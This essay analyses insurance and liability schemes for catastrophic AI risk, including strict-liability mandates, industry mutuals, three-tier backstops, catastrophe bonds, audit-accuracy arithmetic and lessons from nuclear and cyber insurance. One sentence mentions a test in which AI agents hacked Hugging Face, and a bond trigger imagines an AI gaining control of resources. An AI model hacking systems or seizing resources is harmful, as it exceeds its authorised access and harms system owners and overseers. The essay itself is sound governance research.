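*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed copying the legal regime for nuclear power. Trout was then an independent researcher and now works for an AI insurance company.

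The regime would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict and limited, and the developer would have to insure against it. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer and not the businesses using its model. Insurers could then concentrate their capital on one policy instead of spreading it over everyone victims might sue.

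Trout expects the companies that most underestimate the danger to be among the most successful, because they hold back least. Compulsory insurance would make them pay premiums now for the risk of a distant loss that they discount.

The limit on liability is the most contentious part, since it weakens the incentive to take care, just as a developer's inability to pay full damages does. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what developers pay, so a cap set well above their assets, with compulsory insurance, would still be an improvement. Trout suggests that raising the cap beyond $200bn would probably not make developers more careful. Suppose a developer could halve a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. With unlimited liability and enough money to pay, it would save an expected $5bn. With a $200bn cap, it would save $1bn. The cap therefore removes the financial incentive to take any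 such precaution that costs between $1bn and $5bn, though Trout guesses that few developers would take one anyway.

Trout expects that a higher cap would mainly lead AI developers to build less, and counts this as a reason against raising the cap. But a release with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm should go ahead only if it brings at least $10bn in benefits, and a developer that faces $2bn of expected liability has much less reason to check whether it does.

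### A narrow, deep mandate

In 2025 Trout compared two designs for an insurance requirement. A broad, shallow mandate would require many AI developers and users to carry about $100m of cover for all kinds of harm. Trout expects this to achieve little. Insurers would compete for the new market, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest companies would use pure captives, which are insurers that they own and that cover nobody else. A captive moves money between two parts of the same company and gives no outsider a veto.

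Trout prefers a mandate that would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry cover of $2bn or more, and only for named catastrophic risks. Insurers could not exclude, for instance, losses from critical infrastructure failures or biological weapons. They would need a high financial strength rating, and pure captives would not qualify.

Insurers may be unwilling to sell such a policy. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, or $18m to $30m for a $300m policy. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500m. Weil is untroubled if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium, since the premium reflects the risk the developer creates. But if no insurer will quote a price, the mandate effectively bans careful developers as well as careless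 ones.

Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers did not form one. A mutual returns its surplus to members, can borrow their engineers and has reason to fund safety research that helps all of them. The best example is in the nuclear industry, where utilities that belong to the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

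An AI mutual would have only a handful of members, all competing fiercely, and one catastrophe could damage all their finances at once. The leading developers might also favor strict inspections as a way to hold back a newcomer.

A mutual might lobby for weaker rules as well. In response to this worry about insurers in general, Trout notes that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of 1970s and 1980s tort reforms found little sign of insurers' influence. But this evidence concerns ordinary insurers, and an AI mutual would belong to the companies that the rules restrain. Trout also warns that under negligence, where courts tend to measure care against industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive, although a mutual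 would still gain from a lower cap.

### Above the insurers' layer

Even a mandate with high coverage limits would not cover the $10bn accident. Insurers also fear many claims at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include Weil and staff of several insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of 26 insurance products, concludes that conventional liability cover is not enough to deal with this concentration of suppliers.

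The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provides three layers of cover for accidents at US nuclear reactors. Private insurers cover about the first $500m. The nuclear industry covers roughly the next $13bn, according to the same source, though this amount changes with the number of reactors and with inflation. Reactor operators pay for this second layer only after an accident, when each owes a share even if the accident happened at another operator's reactor. The government covers losses beyond that. The first two layers would cover the $10bn accident in full, but little more than 1% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

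*Reinsuring AI* (2025) adapts the three layers to AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses by insuring the insurers. This pool differs from the nuclear industry's, which covers large accidents. Developers would share the cost of routine failures, but taxpayers would cover the disasters that give rivals the strongest reason to monitor each other.

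A public backstop can itself create moral hazard. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, which grounded airlines and stopped construction projects until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting federal programme, which they call a straight subsidy, reduced care. They still favour a backstop for AI, because the government would probably rescue victims and important companies anyway. If it commits in advance, it can demand premiums and security measures in return. The commitment improves care only if those terms depend on how careful the developer is.

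### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes charging other developers for what the responsible one cannot pay. If the $3bn firm caused the $10bn accident, its rivals would owe the remaining $7bn. By taking care, the firm would cut their expected bill by $70m. Care costs the firm only $10m more than it saves, so its rivals would gain by paying the difference or pressing the firm to take care. But a rival that owed a tenth of the bill would save only $7m, so it would not pay the $10m alone. The rivals would have to cooperate, and Friedman suggests safety agreements, shared audits and an antitrust exemption to help them.

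Rivals have the expertise to judge each other's precautions, but companies in a race closely guard the information needed to do so. Friedman would also divide the bill by a formula based on inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue. A developer could lower its share by reducing those inputs, but testing its models better would make no difference to what it owed.

To limit moral hazard, a rule could require the responsible firm to spend everything it has before its rivals pay. The rivals' money would then protect victims without reducing the firm's own losses. Friedman would consider exceptions, for instance if a bankrupt developer was close to a safety breakthrough or its assets might pass to someone more reckless. But every leading developer could hope to qualify for an exception, which would bring the moral hazard back.

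### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors would place money in a separate fund and receive a yearly payment from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The developer's payment would vary with an independent index of its safety practices.

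Each way of defining the catastrophe that triggers a payout involves a trade-off. A court judgment is reliable but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release money quickly but might not match the harm. A trigger based on industry-wide losses avoids arguments about who was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to take care because the payout doesn't depend on responsibility.

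Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the fund. The payment is higher than the expected loss because investors would demand extra for a risk they understand poorly. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the fund would hold about $350m to $500m, enough to cover at most a twentieth of the $10bn accident. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years.

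Trout and colleagues object that the bonds still depend on somebody assessing the developer, which is the difficult part. Reti and Weil compare their index to credit ratings, which Weil cited six months later as an example of how paid assessors go wrong. Bondholders would at least lose money if the index were too generous. Reti and Weil also argue that unsold bonds would be informative, since they might mean the danger was greater than regulators had assumed. But investors might equally have declined to buy because they could not judge the danger, or did not want an asset likely to fail when technology shares collapsed.

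### A fee set by surveying experts

In another 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government indemnify developers for uninsurable harm and charge a fee for each large training run. Trout criticized the fees once charged to nuclear plants because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators had no reason to run it more safely.

To set each developer's fee, the government would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster and survey experts, including developers, on how likely it is. Respondents would also predict one another's answers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, which makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. A developer might still understate the risk to lower its own fee, so the government could ignore that developer's answers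 when setting it.

A fee equal to the expected loss would be $80bn for the release with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and the developer would owe it before training, even if there had been no near miss. No government could compensate anyone after an extinction, so for that risk the fee is really a tax. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, the fee would have the same flaw Trout found in the nuclear fee. Developers would pay less for smaller models but not for more careful work.

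The government would use the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research, with larger matches for projects that more developers supported. Under the standard formula, a project that receives $4m from one developer gets no match, while a project that receives $1m from each of four developers gets another $12m.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the largest losses | Who gains a reason to monitor |
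|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, in *Reinsuring AI* | Taxpayers | Insurers for the first layer, and the government if it sets conditions |
| Friedman's shared liability | Rival developers, until their money runs out | Rivals |
| Reti and Weil's bonds | Investors, up to the size of the fund | Investors |
| Trout's state indemnity | Taxpayers, partly funded by developers' fees | The government, and experts paid for informative answers |

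### Would insurance displace regulation?

If insurers inspected developers, legislators might see less need for a capable public agency. Trout considers this concern warranted, but notes that private rules can lead to public ones, as when insurers backed airbags and then lobbied to make them compulsory. Trout also argues that private regulation works better under a standing threat of government action.

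The nuclear industry's experience supports that last argument. The institute that forced out two executives took its warnings to a federal regulator as well as to the utility's board, and AI developers in the United States have no regulator with comparable powers. An insurer could still refuse to renew a policy, but that threat would be weak if the developer could find a more lenient insurer, or if the mutual depended on the developer's contributions.

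## Can insurers price AI risks they cannot observe well?

An insurer can make money without making any customer more careful. To stay solvent, it has to collect enough in premiums to cover its total claims. To reward care, it has to charge a careful developer less than a careless one, which takes much more information. To cover catastrophes, it has to price events that have happened rarely or never. Insurers of other new technologies have mostly stayed solvent, but they have been less successful at rewarding care, and their record on catastrophes is disputed.

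### What insurers have to see

Trout lists the tools that insurers use against moral hazard. They require very different amounts of information.

| Tool | What the insurer has to observe |
|---|---|
| Deductible, which leaves part of each loss with the developer | The size of the loss |
| Premium that rises with activity | How much the developer trains, deploys or sells |
| Premium that falls with care | The developer's precautions before any accident |
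| Required safeguards | Whether the safeguards are in place and working |
| Monitoring | Changes in the system or the company during the policy |
| Refusing a claim after gross negligence | What the developer did, reconstructed after the accident |
| Refusing to sell cover | Enough to recognize the worst risks |

A deductible needs the least information, but it cannot exceed what the developer can pay. The $3bn firm in the running example would not spend $40m on care even if an accident cost it everything, so no deductible will change its decision. Refusing a claim comes too late to prevent the harm, and if the developer is bankrupt, the victims bear the cost.

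### How accurate an audit must be

Suppose the insurer of the $10bn accident charges $100m to a developer that passes an audit and $200m to one that fails. The audit gives the right answer with probability p. A careful developer expects to pay $100m × p + $200m × (1 − p). A careless one expects to pay $200m × p + $100m × (1 − p). Taking care therefore saves a developer (2p − 1) × $100m in expected premiums.

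If an audit is right only half the time, taking care does not lower a developer's expected premium. Care costs $40m, and the expected savings cover that only if the audit is right at least 70% of the time. A larger gap between the premiums could make up for a less accurate audit. At 60% accuracy, a gap of $200m would make care worth its cost. But a careful developer would then have a 40% chance of being wrongly charged an extra $200m, and would have good reason to dispute the result.

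Real audits may also err more in one direction than the other. If 95% of careful developers pass, but so do 60% of careless ones, taking care saves a developer only 35% of $100m, or $35m. That is not enough, even though the audit correctly passes nearly every careful developer.

### Charging by size

An insurer that cannot observe how careful a firm is can still charge it for each model it releases. Without insurance, the careless $3bn firm expects to pay $60m for the harm from a release, so it will release a model that earns $90m and causes $200m of expected harm. If the law requires full cover and the insurer charges $200m for every release, the firm will hold that model back. The flat premium also stops some worthwhile releases. A careful release costs society $140m, so a model that would earn $170m should be released, but the firm will hold it back because it must pay the $200m premium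 even if it is careful.

Trout relies on this effect to argue that even crude premiums would slow the race between developers. Premiums have this effect only if the insurer measures the activity that creates the risk. A premium based on revenue hardly rises when a company trains a dangerous model for its own use, and it would not have risen at all for the test in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

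### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data breaches is the closest precedent. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses this precedent to argue that insurance will do little to make AI safer. In 2012, US officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them.

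This did not happen, partly because the data were poor. Many companies did not report incidents, and hackers changed their methods, so past losses did not predict future losses well. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, surprised insurers and led to large premium increases.

Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were secure. Their long questionnaires asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Like an audit that most careless developers pass, such a questionnaire does little to separate the careful from the careless. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry instead, so customers learned that better security would not lower their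 premiums.

Cyber insurers may avoid collecting a detailed record of a breach because plaintiffs could obtain it and use it against the policyholder. Trout concedes that lawyers supplied by these insurers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was hacked. Strict liability would weaken the motive to avoid such records, though they could still matter for punitive damages.

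Trout defends cyber insurers mainly on the grounds of solvency. Insurers track their loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, and usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3bn of insured losses, yet the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio was only 32.4%. But a ratio for cyber policies leaves out "silent cyber", the hacking losses that fall on policies written without hacking in mind. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* recounts how NotPetya drew attention to these losses.

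Trout attributes the high claims of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but the pandemic cannot explain a surge that began in 2019. Trout also grants that healthy ratios across the industry are little evidence of whether insurers priced individual customers correctly. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether cyber insurers rewarded care than their conclusions suggest.

### Scans, tests and surcharges

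Cyber insurers have since improved their methods, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). They scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some safeguards to require, including multi-factor authentication. Trout wants AI insurers to begin the same way. These insurers could also attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant.

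These methods reveal more about a system than about the company behind it. A scan can detect an exposed server, but it can't show whether a manager cut a month of testing. Requiring safeguards avoids the need for precise pricing, but somebody has to know which safeguards work. Test results also go out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

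Weil would have insurers charge developers extra for opacity. If the surcharge were $100m, a developer could avoid it by spending $40m on care and proving this to the insurer, which would save it $60m overall. This gives developers a reason to share their records, but the insurer still has to notice what is missing. For example, a developer could share thousands of test results and leave out any record of the meeting at which its managers discussed them.

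In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that the government should require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. Trout also wants disclosure rules, to give insurers information they can use. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that, unlike a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, it does not focus on making the companies liable for harm.

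### Pricing from tests instead of past claims

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that depends less on past claims. The insurer estimates expected losses from how an AI agent performs in tests and how much the customer uses it. It then adjusts for the system's design, its safeguards and the customer's industry, and adds a charge for the risk that many customers will claim at once.

Suppose an AI customer-service agent handles a million requests a year, and tests suggest that one in 100,000 will lead to a claim, with claims averaging $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the failure rate would cut the expected loss by $100,000, and the insurer could lower the premium by that amount without knowing anything else about how careful the policyholder was.

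Testing is promising for pricing frequent, modest failures, though the insurer still has to guess how many of the errors it finds will become claims. It is much less useful for pricing a $10bn accident, because no practical number of customer-service tests will show whether a release has a 1% or a 2% chance of causing one.

The charge for simultaneous claims is also hard to set. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10m in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100m a year, and its payouts will exceed $200m less than once in 500 years. If all the customers use the same model and a single defect would hit them all, the expected annual loss is still $100m, but the insurer owes $10bn once a century on average.

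Most AI deployments depend on the same three suppliers, so one supplier's failure could cause losses for many of an insurer's customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to track how much of their business depends on each supplier and, for now, to exclude losses that begin with a supplier's failure. The exclusion protects the insurer's solvency but leaves its customers to bear those losses. To enforce it, the insurer also needs logs that show whether the model or the customer's own system failed.

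### Did nuclear insurers know better than the government?

Trout's evidence on catastrophes includes a case from nuclear power. According to Trout, American insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. The estimate in the latest government study at the time was one per 20,000. Trout writes that later accident data showed the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

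The one in 400 is an inference from premiums. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, derived it while working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Their formula is

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

- P is the chance, in one reactor-year, of a claim that uses up the policy.
- R is the annual premium.
- F is the share of all losses that comes from such claims.
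- N is the share of the premium that goes on expenses.
- S is the policy limit.
- A adjusts for investment income, refunds and similar features.

For a $300m property policy with a $1m premium, they took F as 75% and N as 30%, which gives one in 571 before the adjustment. They combined the results for commercial insurers' property and liability policies into an estimate of about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200. The ordinary premiums of two industry mutuals were a poor guide to the risk, fitting anything from one in 64 to one in 2,173, because the mutuals could demand more money from their members after an accident.

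The premiums dated from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident. An insurer could have come close to one in 400 by dividing one accident by 517 reactor-years. The official figure was also for a different event, the melting of a reactor core, and Chernick and colleagues warned that the two figures were "not strictly comparable".

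A calculation from 1973, before the accident, gives Trout some support. The risk it derived from liability premiums was one in 1,700, though Chernick and colleagues chose not to follow its method. That estimate was far more pessimistic than the official figure of one in 20,000, which would have implied a less than 3% chance of an accident within 517 reactor-years.

Taylor's (1992) *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, the later study that Trout cites, found that the risk had fallen since the 1970s. But it called the absolute level of risk very uncertain and did not compare it with insurers' estimates, so it does not settle the matter. A closer match is a study circulated by NRC (1982), which put the rate between one in 590 and one in 220. According to NRC (1983), the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations thought that estimate was thirty times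 too high, partly because the institute allowed for safety improvements made after Three Mile Island.

The record suggests that insurers took the danger more seriously than the government did, but it does not show that they could have measured it without an accident to learn from. They also had advantages that AI insurers lack. They inspected each plant, and Trout notes that the resulting surcharges correlate with the regulator's safety reports. Even so, liability premiums seem to have varied mainly with a plant's size and location. These insurers were also pricing limited losses, at most $160m for liability and $300m for property, so their premiums are weak evidence about the chance of a $10bn accident.

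Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not considered. Before September 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price per dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers, who model epidemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, while property insurers who had not foreseen long lockdowns lost heavily. Working through AI disaster scenarios in advance, as Trout recommends, would help insurers only with the kinds of disaster that someone anticipates.

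### What insurers sell in 2026

Businesses that use AI can already buy some cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations and then discussed their disagreements. They found a public position in 461 cases, of which 243 promised cover, 91 excluded the threat and 127 were unclear.

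The 53% share of promised cover measures what insurers say they cover, not what they have paid. The coders treat it as an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without needing to see the contract. The share also depends on the mix of products. Of the 26 products, 14 advertise AI cover and only six are exclusions. None of the 26 covers the combined losses that one failed model could cause across many insurers' customers.

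Exclusions for AI are also spreading. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI on 1 January 2026. W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including directors' liability. The coders judged that it reached 39 of the 55 threats. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions. But most existing policies still do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies, and that insurers had not priced it. This unpriced exposure threatens insurers' solvency and their ability to reward care.

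Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated, noting that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6bn business in the United States. CSIS, a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. According to its *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. The most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Both forecasts could be right, because cyber insurance did grow but, as CSIS notes, took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

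Frontier developers need far more cover than businesses that use their models. Among the specialist AI liability products in the survey, Armilla's has a limit of $25m and the one from Trout's employer has a limit of $50m. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced. Developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of AI catastrophe.

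Insurers told Trout they might sell catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, which would also be expensive. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%. If half the premium went on claims, the method Chernick and colleagues used would imply a 3% to 5% chance each year of a claim that used up the policy. Insurers may believe the risk is that high, or they may be charging extra because they do not know how high it is. In the second case, a careful developer will pay as much as a careless one.
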